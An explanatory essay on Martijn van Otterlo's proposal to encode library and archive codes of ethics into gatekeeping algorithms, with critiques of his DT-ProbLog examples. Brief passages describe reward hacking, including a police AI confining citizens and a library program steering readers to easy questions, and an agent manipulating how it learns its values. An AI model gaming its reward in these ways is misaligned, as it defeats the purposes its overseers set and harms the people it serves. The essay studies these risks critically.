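# Martijn van Otterlo's "Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias": professional codes of ethics for algorithms in libraries and archives

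## The paper and the problem it addresses

*Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* is about how computer programs that do the work of librarians and archivists can be made to act on the values of those professions. Martijn van Otterlo, a Dutch machine learning researcher, posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 5 January 2018. Both professions publish codes of ethics that state the values and conduct they expect of their members. Van Otterlo proposes building these codes into the programs as a deliberate bias, and having the programs learn what the codes leave open from data and human practitioners. He offers this as a research strategy and reports no working system.

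Van Otterlo was at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam when he wrote the paper. His field was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. He also knew libraries from a practical project called BLIIPS, which aimed to make a public library building work like Google. Visitors would type in a query, and sensors and their smartphones would guide them to the right shelf. The building would also serve as a laboratory in which algorithms could improve the library's services by experiment. Van Otterlo admits that this sort of work quickly runs into problems of monitoring and surveillance, so the paper deals with difficulties in his own work.

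Van Otterlo published two companion texts in late 2017. His chapter *From Intended Archivists to Intentional Algivists*, in the collection *Archives in Liquid Times*, makes the argument for archives only and calls the algorithmic archivist an "algivist". The gatekeeping paper, from 2018, extends the argument to libraries and changes the word to "codementalist", from "code" and "documentalist", the bibliographer Paul Otlet's name for a new kind of information worker who would analyse and distribute knowledge as well as store it. The other companion text, the conference paper *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes*, covers the technical side and presents small logic programs that compute the best action in an ethical dilemma. It lists the gatekeeping paper as "in review", while Tilburg University's repository lists the gatekeeping paper as a report.

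### Librarians and archivists as gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a person, institution or program that decides which information reaches whom. Librarians and archivists do much of their gatekeeping long before anyone asks for anything, when they select, order and describe material. Archivists keep incoming records that have lasting legal, administrative or research value and discard the rest. Archival records are often unique, so discarding one can lose it permanently, whereas a library can usually buy another copy of a book. Libraries shelve by a standard subject scheme such as Dewey's, but archivists keep together the records of each person or office that produced them to preserve their context, which requires close knowledge of how the organisation worked. A librarian can download a ready-made catalogue entry for a published book, while an archivist has to write one, and it may describe only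 a whole box, such as "tax records, 2016", and not the individual papers inside.

Access involves both control, such as closed stacks, identity checks and limits on photocopying, and service, in which the archivist finds the parts of the collection that bear on a user's question. Van Otterlo argues that people who use archives depend on the archivist far more than library readers depend on the librarian, especially for this service. Archive users usually can't browse open shelves or search a catalogue that lists every item, as library readers can, and the person who selected, arranged and described the material may be the only one who knows where to look. He illustrates this with Jorge, the blind librarian in Umberto Eco's novel *The Name of the Rose*. Another monk keeps the catalogue, but readers looking for a forgotten book go to Jorge because he knows what the titles mean. Jorge thinks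 laughter is sinful and hides Aristotle's book on comedy. An archivist who writes a vague description or gives a half-hearted answer can keep a document from a reader about as effectively as by locking it away, and the reader may never find out.

*Excuse me, how do I commit suicide?* (Južnič, Urbanija and colleagues, 2001) tested whether gatekeepers in Slovenian public libraries would be reluctant to help with requests they might find disturbing. Using the "mystery shopper" method, researchers posed as ordinary customers and asked for material on suicide and necrophilia and for pictures of corpses. By van Otterlo's account, most of the librarians were not shocked at all and treated the questions as plain requests for information. He reads this as professional conduct, in which librarians provide information without judging the person who asks.

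Južnič and colleagues drew a less flattering conclusion, attributing what they found to the quality of reference service rather than to ethical difficulties. In the passage that van Otterlo quotes, they wrote that librarians satisfied the need for information "as much as they felt inclined to do so". That would also fit librarians who gave everybody the same indifferent service. The finding that moral disapproval did not shape the answers is therefore not evidence that a code of ethics was the reason.

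The librarians' norm also differs from the public's. In a University of Illinois survey of 1,181 people, summarised by suicideinfo.ca, 66% of the librarians thought that books describing how to commit suicide should be available to anyone. Of the public, 10% agreed, and 71% did not want such books in the library at all. An algorithm designed to follow a librarian's ethics would apply a view that most of the people it served might reject.

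Van Otterlo contrasts the Slovenian librarians with Facebook, which in 2017 was working on software to predict which of its users might attempt suicide. He imagines Facebook telling a user's friend that its algorithm has analysed the user's posts and put the probability of suicide at 0.63, and asking the friend to keep an eye on him. The librarian answers a question that somebody has asked, whereas Facebook infers the state of mind of somebody who may have asked for nothing, and can act on this by alerting friends or limiting what the person sees. In the 2017 conference paper, van Otterlo adds that librarians have simple, open guidelines, while Facebook sets its rules unilaterally, discloses its intentions only in part and has a business model to protect.

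The comparison is weaker on the first point than on the second. It is hard to say whether a person in despair is better served by the requested book or by a worried friend, and the mystery shopper study provides no evidence either way. Van Otterlo grants that some may find the librarians' strictness ethically troubling. But anyone can look up what the library profession expects of its members and object to it, which no outsider could do with Facebook's software.

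### From the reading room to software

The early thinkers of information science expected technology to eliminate gatekeepers. Otlet, H. G. Wells and the American engineer Vannevar Bush all described machines or networks that would open the world's recorded knowledge to each individual, and in 1982 the information scientist Wilfred Lancaster quoted a forecast of people searching from terminals at home without a librarian. Van Otterlo thinks they got most of what they wanted in Google, Wikipedia and the smartphone. But they gave little thought to side effects, and search engines and social networks became the new gatekeepers. He attributes this change to two processes.

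Digitalization turns physical interactions into stored data. Decades ago, buying a pair of jeans left no trace except in the shop assistant's memory. The same purchase now leaves records of searches on the shop's website, security-camera footage, a phone's contact with the shop's Wi-Fi and a card payment, mostly held by private companies. Librarians long treated borrowing records as confidential, because people who know that someone is watching may not read what they want to read. But an e-reader can log which pages someone reads, when they read them and which passages they highlight. Buying a book has also become more like borrowing one. In 2009 Amazon withdrew copies of several e-books, including George Orwell's *1984*, from customers who had already paid for them.

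Algorithmization means handing more and more tasks to algorithms that use such data. An algorithm is any finite procedure with well-defined steps, such as a detailed recipe, but van Otterlo is concerned with programs that adapt and that act with little human involvement. The two processes reinforce each other, because more data give algorithms more to work on and algorithms produce new data. For example, face recognition identifies the people in a photograph and so reveals who knows whom.

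In 2017, van Otterlo judged that libraries and archives were well into digitalization, with projects such as Google Books and the European portal Europeana, but that algorithmization had hardly begun there. He expected it to reach archives later than libraries because archives differ so much in how they select, order and catalogue. He calls the moment when algorithms perform all the core tasks of the profession the "documentalist singularity", and says the only question is when it will come. He offers little argument for this beyond the general progress of AI. The ethical problem does not depend on this prediction, though, since a program that only ranks search results is already a gatekeeper.

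### Why no algorithm is neutral

People tend to trust algorithms because they run on mathematics. Van Otterlo responds with two rules that a bank might use for life insurance. Under the first, the bank refuses a policy to any woman over 60. Under the second, it refuses one whenever f(sex) × g(age) is greater than 3.78, and he asks the reader to assume that both rules always give the same decisions. He does not specify f and g, but f could be 1 for women and 0 for men, and g could be the customer's age times 0.063. The product would then be 0 for all men and would exceed 3.78 only for women over 60.

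Both rules are exact and discriminate against the same people, but only the first does so openly. A woman turned down under the second would see a formula and a threshold with no apparent rationale. If the bank's software had learned f, g and the threshold from past data, she would also have to examine the data and the learning procedure before she could judge whether the decision was fair.

The insurance example proves that an algorithm can be both precise and unfair. Van Otterlo wants to say that every algorithm is biased, which the example does not prove, so he uses a wider sense of the word. In machine learning, a "bias" is anything besides the data that steers what a program learns or does, such as the programmer's choice of one type of model over another. Some bias of this kind is unavoidable, and it is often useful because it makes the learning task easier. The "ethical bias" in his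 title is bias in this sense, and means values that someone has put into an algorithm on purpose. Much of the paper's persuasiveness comes from moving between the two senses, and a reader who takes "bias" to mean only prejudice will find the proposal baffling.

An experiment with rankings supports the broader claim better. In *The Public and its Algorithms*, Birkbak and Carlsen (2016) turned the stated missions of three companies into rules for ranking the same small set of scientific documents. Google says it aims to "organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful", and its search engine treats a page as more important when more pages link to it, so the Google rule ranked documents by their number of citations. Facebook speaks of giving people the power to share, and its feed favours what friends like, so the Facebook rule gave priority to citations from an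 author's co-authors. Twitter wanted a global conversation, so the Twitter rule gave the most weight to citations from people who were not co-authors.

The three rules put the documents in different orders. Birkbak and Carlsen wrote simple stand-ins for the companies' software, so the result doesn't show how the real software behaves. But any ranking needs a criterion, and each of these three is defensible, so someone has to choose. That choice determines which document a reader sees first. A librarian who lays out five books on a table also makes such a choice, but the reader can ask her why.

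To classify the harms that can follow, van Otterlo uses the work of Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues (2016), who trace ethical problems to weak, unreadable or faulty evidence, unfair outcomes, changes in how people understand the world and the difficulty of finding out who is responsible. He adds his own five classes of algorithm, ordered roughly by how much they can do by themselves. Algorithms that infer, such as search engines, draw conclusions from data as they stand. They threaten privacy by linking texts, images and sounds that used to be in separate files, and they determine what a searcher can find, starting with which pages they index. Algorithms that learn look for general patterns and apply them to individuals. The resulting profile can reveal a religion or sexual orientation that a reader never disclosed, and can narrow the reader's search results based on group statistics that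 may be wrong for that person. Algorithms that optimize look for the action with the highest expected score under a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. They often experiment on users to raise that score, and whoever writes the reward function decides what counts as good access. Algorithms with a physical presence, in robots and sensors, extend monitoring to the building, where a visitor may not notice it, and a robot can also hurt someone. The last class, superintelligence, is AI that surpasses human intelligence. It would raise the question of whether a machine can itself be responsible for what it grants or withholds, but van Otterlo leaves most of that discussion aside.

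The story that opens the algivist chapter gives most of these powers to one machine. A lecturer in technology ethics visits an archive of the future to read the papers of Mindbook, the successor to Facebook. The robot at the desk, named Paul, has scanned and arranged the whole collection, and it plots an efficient route past 16 boxes. Five more are off limits because another researcher with a similar question has a much higher combined score for citations and social-media coverage. Paul has also calculated from the lecturer's diary, energy levels and the weather forecast that the lecturer will not put in enough hours anyway. Its task is to maximise the impact of the archive while controlling costs and looking after the interests of Mindbook, which donated the papers. The lecturer knows all this and thinks it unfair, but has to accept it. Secrecy is therefore only part of the trouble. Paul's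 makers chose what it should maximise, and publishing the formula would not give the lecturer access to the five boxes.

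## How a professional code would guide an algorithm

Van Otterlo wants the goals of a gatekeeping machine to come from a text that a profession has already written for its own members.

### What the codes contain

Van Otterlo lists five purposes of a code of ethics. A profession can use one to discipline members who misbehave, advise those facing a hard decision, teach newcomers and inspire people to do the right thing. The fifth purpose is publicity, which tells outsiders what conduct to expect and gives them some reason to trust the profession. The proposal depends mostly on publicity, because a program cannot feel shame or inspiration but outsiders can compare its behaviour with a published rule.

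Some codes are prescriptive lists of dos and don'ts. Others are aspirational and describe ideal results, leaving the professional to find a way to reach them. Van Otterlo compares this to the difference in ethics between following rules and judging actions by their consequences. The distinction matters for a machine because a "don't" can block an action directly, whereas a programmer has to turn an ideal into a measure of how good each outcome is.

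Van Otterlo's main example is a 1955 rule that archivists should promote access to records "to the fullest extent consistent with the public interest" but also "carefully observe any proper restrictions" on their use. He attributes the rule to the Society of American Archivists, the profession's main body in the United States, but it comes from *The Archivist's Code*, which the National Archives wrote to guide its own staff. The society approved its first official code only in 1980, according to the entry *code of ethics for archivists* in its dictionary of archival terms. The error matters a little because an employer's guidance to its staff does not have the same authority as an agreement among the members of a profession.

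The Society of American Archivists' 1992 version came with a commentary that explained the rules. For example, archivists should try to tell users about parallel research on the same materials and, if the researchers agree, give each the other's name. For apparent conflicts, the commentary referred people to the code itself and to the judgment of experienced archivists. The society dropped the commentary in 2005, apparently because it had proved less useful and might create legal liability. The preamble to the 2005 version, the *Code of Ethics for Archivists*, calls the code a framework that "does not provide the solution to specific problems". The commentary had come closest to telling anyone what to do in a particular case, so dropping it was a loss for programmers.

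In 2012 the society separated values from conduct. Its statement of core values now sets out what archivists believe, for instance that access to records is essential in personal, academic, business and government life. Its code of ethics sets out how they should behave, and turns that belief into an instruction to "minimize restrictions and maximize ease of access". Van Otterlo remarks that this sounds very much like a utilitarian calculation, but the code lacks the weights that such a calculation needs. Hamer points out in *Ethics of Archival Practice* that archivists are to balance the competing interests of everyone involved, but the 2012 code gives no guidance on how to weigh them.

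### Three meanings of "bias"

Van Otterlo's argument moves from the faults of algorithms to their cure through three meanings of the word "bias". At first it means unfair distortion, as in the insurance rule, then the assumptions that a learning program needs before it can learn anything from data, and finally the deliberate values of the title. His example of the second meaning is a robot that learns what happens when it moves objects around. A programmer can limit the robot to considering whether two objects end up close together, far apart or somewhere in between, and can tell it that green objects are usually heavy and that nothing can rest on a ball. This makes the task easier by reducing the possibilities the robot has to consider, but if the green objects happen to be light, it starts with a false assumption.

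The link between the first meaning and the last is clearest in the companion conference paper. In it, van Otterlo observes that the trouble with algorithms seems to come mainly from invisible biases, whereas a code of ethics is meant to be "a fully transparent bias on the behavior of professionals". Since learning programs need a bias anyway, he proposes using a code of ethics as that bias.

Part of this argument relies on using the word "bias" for both assumptions and unfairness. Learning programs need assumptions, but that doesn't mean they have to be unfair. A rule about balls also differs from a rule about access, because the robot can test the first by trying to put a cup on a ball, while no amount of data could prove that archivists ought to promote access.

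But one can make the argument without the word. Whoever builds a gatekeeping program has to give it some goals and limits before it starts to learn. Companies usually choose these in private, while librarians and archivists have published theirs, so builders should start from the published ones. This argument is reasonable, and it does not depend on the claim that every algorithm is unfair. But starting from a published code does not guarantee a fair result. The first insurance rule was unfair even though it was completely open, and a profession can publish an unfair rule too.

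### Why watching professionals is not enough

A builder could also skip the code of ethics and have the program learn by watching archivists at work. The simplest way is imitation. Van Otterlo describes a robot, from his project with Bogdan Moldovan and others, that learned to tidy a shelf. It first handled the objects to find out how they moved. Then it watched a person rearrange them, worked out which arrangements the person wanted, and planned its own moves to produce one. A program that imitates someone can copy their exact movements, reproduce the result or learn what good results have in common. An archive would need the last of these, because no two collections are alike. The program would also have to learn which parts of the demonstration to ignore, such as the archivist drumming their fingers.

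In inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible, instead of being given one. Suppose an archivist regularly gives a student's vague question as much time as a professor's precise one. The program might infer that she values equal treatment, and could then act on that value in situations she has never faced. Van Otterlo assumes here that moral values can be expressed as rewards.

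He thinks this might work for simple choices. He cites a virtual-reality driving experiment by Sütfeld and colleagues (2017), in which a single scale for the value of each potential victim described people's decisions fairly well, although they chose less consistently under time pressure. An archivist's values are harder to infer because they draw on intuition as well as reasoning, work over different lengths of time and may not fit on one scale. The program also has to represent the same things in the world as the archivist does. If it has no concept of a donor, for example, it cannot learn that she is protecting one.

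Different motives can also lead to the same act. The Slovenian librarians who answered the mystery shoppers' questions about suicide may have been upholding a principle, or they may not have cared much. A program observing them would have had no better way than the researchers to determine their motives.

Even a program that had learned the right values might be impossible to check, because purely statistical methods tend to produce models that people cannot read. These methods also make little use of what experts already know. The program may also satisfy a reward in ways that nobody wanted. Van Otterlo imagines a police AI that reduces crime by keeping all citizens in their homes forever. A library program rewarded for satisfied readers might steer them towards easy questions. This danger affects any program that maximises a reward, whether or not it learns by watching people, and that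 includes the one he proposes. A code helps only if one of its rules happens to forbid the shortcut.

A better reason to want a code, which van Otterlo does not emphasize, is that it is at least an attempt to write down what archivists should do. A program trained only on what archivists actually do would also learn their laziness and favouritism.

### From written rules to rewards and actions

Van Otterlo describes the archivist and the program in the same terms, as rational agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome, so that a professional code can be built into the program. He borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea that it can be useful to explain a system by its beliefs and goals even if it has no mind. One can say, for instance, that Google believes van Otterlo likes Lego and wants to show him advertisements for it. Professional codes already use this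 vocabulary. The 1955 access rule contains a goal, to promote access, and a limit on how far to pursue it. It also presupposes beliefs, such as that certain disclosures would harm the public.

The builders would write the code's rules as declarative knowledge, meaning explicit statements that people can read and the program can reason with. These rules would set boundaries, and the program would learn what they leave open. For example, "promote access" is a goal without a method, so the program would learn from how archivists pursue it, such as by suggesting a second collection to a reader. It would also learn how to weigh conflicting values, such as users' privacy and freedom of information.

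The 2012 division between values and conduct fits this design well. The core values would bias the reward function and so affect how the program scores each outcome, while the rules of conduct would bias its choice of action directly. The program's decision can depend on whether a principle is treated as a value or as a rule of conduct. Suppose a box of letters reveals a living person's illness, and opening it adds 1 point for each of 60 readers and subtracts 50 for that person. If privacy is only one value in the reward function, the total is +10 and the program opens the box. If a strict rule of conduct keeps such letters closed, the box stays closed whatever the total.

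Van Otterlo also suggests that builders could add privacy law to the code as another set of limits, and that users could choose some settings for themselves. Because the rules are in logical form, he thinks it might be possible to prove that the program complies with them.

This approach depends on translating the code into a form that a program can follow, which van Otterlo leaves to later research. Someone has to decide what counts as a "proper" restriction or as the "public interest". If programmers define these terms, they are again making the choices that the code was supposed to take away from them. If the program learns them from archivists, the difficulties of learning by observation return. In the companion paper, van Otterlo suggests borrowing from researchers who turn legal texts into logic. In the gatekeeping paper, he assumes, given the rapid progress of AI, that all such problems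 can be solved in principle.

### The eight parts of IntERMeDIUM

Van Otterlo calls his research strategy IntERMeDIUM, after the "intermedium" through which the computing pioneer Joseph Licklider expected people to reach all recorded knowledge. Each of the name's eight capital letters stands for one part of the strategy.

The codementalist is *intentional*, meaning that its builders describe it in terms of beliefs, desires, intentions and goals. It is *executable*, because the code of ethics runs as part of the program. Some archivists have called for an enforceable code, under which offenders could lose their licence or face liability, as doctors and lawyers can. An executable code should prevent the harm that such penalties only punish afterwards. The codementalist is also *reward-based*. It takes its core values from the code and adjusts their relative weights using data, feedback and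 the experience of human archivists. Its moral reasoning is *utilitarian*, so it compares the consequences of each option for everyone affected and picks the option with the best overall balance.

*Declarative* means that people can inspect all of the machine's ethical bias at any time and get an explanation of each decision in terms they understand. Builders could also copy this knowledge into other codementalists and test it by model checking, an automatic search for situations in which a program would violate a stated requirement. *Inductive* means that the machine learns what nobody could write down in advance, keeps learning while in use and queries human archivists for advice. These two parts are hard to combine. Deep learning, which van Otterlo counts among the most powerful methods of the time, is a poor fit if everything ethical that the machine learns has to be readable.

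*Moral* limits the research to ethics and leaves skills such as vision and language to the rest of AI. Ethics probably can't be separated from these skills so completely, because a program has to understand a letter to notice that it reveals an illness. If it misreads the letter, good rules will not protect the person concerned. *Machine*, the last part, reflects van Otterlo's expectation that machines will gradually take over the main operations of archives and libraries, with humans training them.

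Van Otterlo describes the code as a "moral contract" between human and machine. In the companion paper, he relates the phrase to proposals in machine learning for contracts and for models that people specify only in part. The machine does not agree to anything and has nothing to lose, so the code is a contract only in the loose sense that it is a published specification people can use to check what the machine does. Van Otterlo leaves legal and social scholars to work out who is liable when the machine breaks the contract.

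### When principles conflict

The codes are least helpful when two of their principles conflict, which seems to happen often. For *Beyond codes of ethics* (2016), Ferguson, Thornley and Gibb interviewed 77 people in Britain, Ireland and Australia, mostly librarians, archivists and academics, about ethical dilemmas in information work. They collected 86 cases, 75 of them new and 11 already public. They counted 58 as significant dilemmas of library or information ethics, and in 33 of these, two professional principles conflicted. The interviewers had asked for dilemmas, so the figures don't measure how often a code settles a matter easily. Academic libraries also dominate the sample.

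Two cases from the same interviewee show the difficulty a program would face. In one, a lecturer who suspected a student of plagiarism asked for the student's borrowing records, and the library refused. In the other, the library's alarm caught a student who had been taking posters out of books on teaching. The library manager told the student's tutor without being asked, and the university decided not to give her a reference, which effectively ended her plans to teach. The interviewee justified keeping confidentiality only in the first case by distinguishing information about what somebody borrows from information about how somebody behaves.

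Ferguson and colleagues note that they would have missed this distinction if they had looked only at the outcomes. A program that learned from records of past decisions would probably miss it too. Other librarians found a less obvious solution. When police asked two libraries to remove books on bomb-making, both took them off the open shelves but let readers request them. The interviewees rarely mentioned codes, although most knew the principles of their profession well.

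Van Otterlo knows this study and accepts that codes are not sufficient when rules conflict. He proposes that the program learn from practitioners how much each value weighs, then calculate which action is best in the circumstances. This is a smaller task than learning a morality from scratch, because the code already names the values. People could also read the weights that the program had learned. But the code would give the least guidance in the hardest cases, where the decision would depend on weights the program inferred from behaviour. Van Otterlo considers that method insufficient by itself.

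### The individual and the total

In the example of the letters, the program exposed one person's illness because 60 readers each gained a little. A utilitarian machine will do this whenever the combined gains are large enough. Van Otterlo concedes in a footnote to the companion paper that maximising the average good could be bad for specific individuals. In the gatekeeping paper, he criticises commercial algorithms for this same problem, since a search engine that does well on average may still deprive particular users of what they need.

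Van Otterlo's only safeguard for individual rights is that all values and decision procedures are declarative and open to inspection. Inspection would help a person challenge a decision if somebody had the power to change it. Otherwise, it would only show her how other people's interests outweighed hers. The safeguard also fits badly with the codes that are supposed to guide the machine. Van Otterlo quotes the Universal Declaration on Archives of 2011, under which everyone should have access to archives, but only within the law and with respect for "the rights of individuals, creators, owners and users". Respecting a right normally means not overriding it for a small benefit to many other people.

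The design could give a better answer, since a rule of conduct could rule out some actions before any calculation. But van Otterlo does not specify whether the rule or the calculation prevails when they conflict. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) describes a later program that compares the possible outcomes of each action and tests whether one could defend the action in hindsight, both on utilitarian grounds and on grounds of duty. The program starts each action with a score of 1, subtracts the probability of every outcome that fails the test, and picks the action with the highest score. A breach of duty therefore counts against an action however many people benefit, but it does not necessarily rule the action out, because the alternatives can lose points as well.

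### Who chooses the code

Van Otterlo asks which of the many codes should be built into the algorithm and who should decide, but he answers neither question. The options he mentions for who decides are the professionals themselves, committees of experts, programmers and more democratic methods. Each has an obvious drawback. Librarians might choose rules that most of the public rejects, as the survey on suicide books suggests, while a public vote might remove the protection that the librarians' code gives readers with unpopular questions. Leaving the choice to programmers would change little from the present situation. Van Otterlo also leaves open who would decide when the code needs revision.

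Ferguson and colleagues cite a code of conduct at Library and Archives Canada that includes a "duty of loyalty" to the government, which could conflict with the code of the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions. A program there might handle a request for papers that embarrass a minister quite differently depending on which code its builders had used.

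## A worked example: who may publish an archive document first

In November 2017, Van Otterlo had presented four programs short enough to check by hand in the companion conference paper; the gatekeeping paper contains none. Three of the four solve puzzles from the literature on machine ethics, and the fourth decides which researcher may publish an archive document first.

### How DT-ProbLog chooses an action

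The programs are written in DT-ProbLog, a language for decisions with uncertain results. Van den Broeck, Thon and colleagues, including Van Otterlo, introduced it in *DTProbLog* (2010). The language builds on Prolog, in which a programmer writes facts and if-then rules instead of a sequence of commands. In DT-ProbLog, a fact or rule can also carry a probability. In an example from the ProbLog manual, a burglary sets off an alarm with probability 0.9. The programmer marks the choices the program has to make and gives each outcome a reward, which can be negative. The program then finds the choices with the highest expected reward, which is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome.

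In KU Leuven's *Umbrella*, a tutorial for the language, the chance of rain is 0.3 and the chance of wind is 0.5, and rain and wind together break an umbrella. Staying dry adds 60 points to the score. Carrying an umbrella subtracts 2, wearing a raincoat subtracts 20 and breaking the umbrella subtracts 40. Somebody who takes only the umbrella stays dry with probability 0.85 and breaks it with probability 0.15, so the expected score is 0.85 × 60 − 0.15 × 40 − 2 = 43. Taking nothing scores 42 and taking only the raincoat scores 40, so the program selects the umbrella.

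Van Otterlo applies the same arithmetic to a moral question in the "cake or death" puzzle. An agent does not know whether it is right to bake a cake or to kill three people, and it considers the two equally likely. Baking earns 1 point if baking is right, and killing earns 3 if killing is right. Baking straight away therefore has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and killing straight away has one of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent can also ask a companion which is right and then do it, for an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0. The agent asks because that option has the highest expected score.

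Van Otterlo took this version from *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016), but he credits the original puzzle to *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015). Armstrong worried that an agent might manipulate how it learns its values, because new values can conflict with those it already has. Van Otterlo's example shows why an uncertain agent might ask for guidance, but it leaves out the problem of manipulation, because the chance of each answer is 0.5 whatever the agent does.

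The result also depends heavily on the rewards. Killing earns 3 points when it is right and loses none when it is wrong, so an agent that cannot ask will kill. If the programmer deducted 3 points for wrongly killing the three people, killing would score 0 on average and the agent would bake.

Whether a program asks for advice also depends on the penalty for asking. In another of van Otterlo's puzzles, a robot has to fetch a valuable object from a room that may be on fire, without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. Asking loses 0.5 points if there is a fire, but it still raises the best expected score from 5.625 to 7.675. In a cake-or-death variant with seven potential victims, however, he sets the penalty at 20 points, and the program kills without asking. In the simple version of cake-or-death, any penalty above 0.5 would have the same effect. An archive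 would face this problem if its program had to weigh an archivist's time against the benefit of asking for advice.

### Four researchers and two documents

Van Otterlo uses the archive program to model a dilemma about equal intellectual access, the principle that users should get equally good help in finding material, whatever their standing. Four researchers, Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan, want to publish two documents. The one about Area 51, a secretive American air base, is worth 100 points if it makes an impact, and the one about stamps is worth 1. Each document can go to only one researcher, and no researcher can get both.

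The program predicts impact from two measures of a researcher's standing. The first is the h-index, which combines output and citations: a researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. The second is the size of the researcher's social network. One of the rules is:

`0.9::authority(X) :- person(X), h_index(X, high).`

In the example, a person with a high h-index has authority with probability 0.9, and a person with a low h-index has it with probability 0.2. A person with a large social network has reach with probability 0.9, and a person with a small one has it with probability 0.1. Either authority or reach is enough for impact.

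Carol has a low h-index and a large network, so she lacks authority with probability 0.8 and reach with probability 0.1. She fails to make an impact only if she lacks both, so her chance of impact is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92. Ann has a high h-index and a small network, so her chance is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The program therefore gives Area 51 to Carol and the stamps to Ann, for an expected total of 92 + 0.91 = 92.91, the figure van Otterlo reports.

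Dan has a high h-index, but the program contains no entry for his network, so he gets only the 0.90 from his authority. A small network would have put him level with Ann, and a large one would have raised him to 0.99 and won him the main document. The program treats missing information as no reach, which in a real archive would penalise people the archive had little information about.

Van Otterlo also meant researchers to benefit from their colleagues. Ann is connected to Bob on ResearchGate, a social network for academics, and Bob is connected to Carol on Google Scholar. Each connection is supposed to give a 0.5 chance of help. But the printed rule for impact requires help between a researcher and a document, while the program defines help only between two researchers. The connections also have different names in the rules and the data. The help rule therefore has no effect, which is why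 the total comes to exactly 92.91 without it. If the rule worked as van Otterlo apparently intended, Bob's chance of impact would rise from 0.28 to about 0.79 and the total to about 95.4, but Carol and Ann would still get the same documents.

### What training changes

Van Otterlo grants that the decision may seem arbitrary, because nobody has justified the probabilities. He proposes learning them from records of who made an impact in the past. The records show only the impact, not whether authority or reach caused it, so the learning algorithm alternates between estimating the causes and adjusting the probabilities to fit. In these invented records, Ann succeeded with four documents and failed with a fifth, Dan succeeded every time, and Bob and Carol each failed with the only document they tried.

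After training, the program gives Area 51 to Dan and the stamps to Ann, and the total rises to 101. Van Otterlo says that this makes sense because both have high h-indices. The learned numbers hardly support that explanation. A high h-index now gives authority with probability 1.0, but a low one gives it with probability 0.99999999. The chances of reach are 0.304 for a large network and 0.393 for a small one, which leads to the following chances of impact:

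| Researcher | h-index | Social network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | high | small | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| Bob | low | small | 0.28 | 0.999999994 |
| Carol | low | large | 0.92 | 0.999999993 |
| Dan | high | no entry | 0.90 | 1.0 |

Dan's lead over Carol on the main document is worth less than a millionth of a point. He has no lead over Ann, so the program could swap their documents without changing the total.

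The learned numbers also contradict the records. If a high h-index guaranteed authority, and authority guaranteed impact, Ann could not have failed with her fifth document. Bob and Carol have only failures, which does not fit near-certain success for a low h-index. Van Otterlo warns in a footnote that the algorithm had very little data and that the exact numbers are only for illustration. But a shortage of data does not explain estimates that rule out some of the data, so there was probably a mistake in the training run or in the printed results. The decision is still reasonable, since somebody who simply read the records would also prefer Ann or Dan.

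Training also left the program's values unchanged. It changed the estimates of who would make an impact, but the rewards stayed at 100 and 1, as van Otterlo had set them. His research strategy, IntERMeDIUM, relies on learning how much weight to give conflicting values, but impact is the only value in this example.

### Readable rules from the wrong source

The example does support van Otterlo's case for readable programs. Anyone who can follow an if-then rule can see that the h-index affects the decision, ask why it should, and propose a different number. The broken help rule and the gap in Dan's data are just as visible. But these faults were still published, so readable rules are a safeguard only if somebody reads them closely, and a real archive would need far more rules than this example has.

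The printed program leaves out the constraints that limit each document to one researcher and each researcher to one document. Van Otterlo mentions only in a footnote that he added them. Without them, the printed rewards would favour giving both documents to all four researchers, for a total of 304.01. Several people can read a document even though only one can be the first to publish it, so the constraints make researchers compete for access they could otherwise share.

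A bigger weakness is that the program does not encode any sentence from a professional code. Van Otterlo describes its rules as implementing choices based on the quality of academic scholarship, a standard for judging researchers that he chose himself. The example shows that DT-ProbLog can represent a decision about access and that training can change the decision, but it does not test his proposal's distinctive idea of starting from values that a profession has already agreed on.

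### Equal intellectual access

Ranking researchers by their standing also fits badly with the principle of equal access, which the example is meant to address. Van Otterlo takes that principle from Elena Danielson's *The Ethics of Access* (1989). Danielson, an archivist at the Hoover Institution, describes how the historian Alfred McCoy spent seven months going through 600 boxes of US Army records. He found that the army's account of Ferdinand Marcos's war record differed greatly from the heroic story the Philippine president told. The records were open to everybody, but most scholars could not have managed such a search. If an archivist tells one reader which box to open and leaves another to look through all 600, the two do not have equal access in practice.

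Danielson tested the principle by putting hypothetical cases to several historians, students and archivists. In one, an undergraduate and a leading authority come to the archive to work on the same subject. The students thought both should get equal staff time. The professional historians would have sent the undergraduate to the published material first, while a historian who also taught believed the student needed more time than the expert. In another case, a hack editor asks for a good manuscript that he can publish quickly, and the archive has a splendid one. The respondents all believed in equal access but were very uncomfortable about giving it to him.

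Their reason was that most manuscripts are published only once, so a bad edition wastes the opportunity. This also gives van Otterlo's program some justification. But Danielson points out that an archivist who took this reasoning to its extreme would become an "intellectual matchmaker", pairing each source with the most appropriate researcher. She warns that once archivists label some researchers as less deserving, the system is "open to flagrant abuse".

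Van Otterlo's program is such a matchmaker, but a poor one, because it does not consider whether Carol knows anything about Area 51. A hack editor with a low h-index and a large following would have the same 0.92 chance of impact as Carol, so the program would not keep the manuscript from him.

The program also conflicts with the *American Library Association-Society of American Archivists Joint Statement on Access*, under which a repository should make its research materials available on equal terms and should not grant any researcher privileged or exclusive use. The version that Danielson quotes allows exceptions only where the law, a donor or the terms of a purchase require them, so a researcher's high h-index would not justify one.

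Van Otterlo himself presents a very similar rule as a worry in his story of the robot archivist Paul. The lecturer loses five boxes to a rival because of a score that combines the h-index with social media coverage, which are close to the program's two measures. Suppose the lecturer has a low h-index and a small network, and the rival has a high h-index and a large network. The program would compute their chances of impact as 0.28 and 0.99, so the rival would get the boxes. Publishing from them would probably bring the rival more citations and attention, and so an even better chance of winning the next contest.

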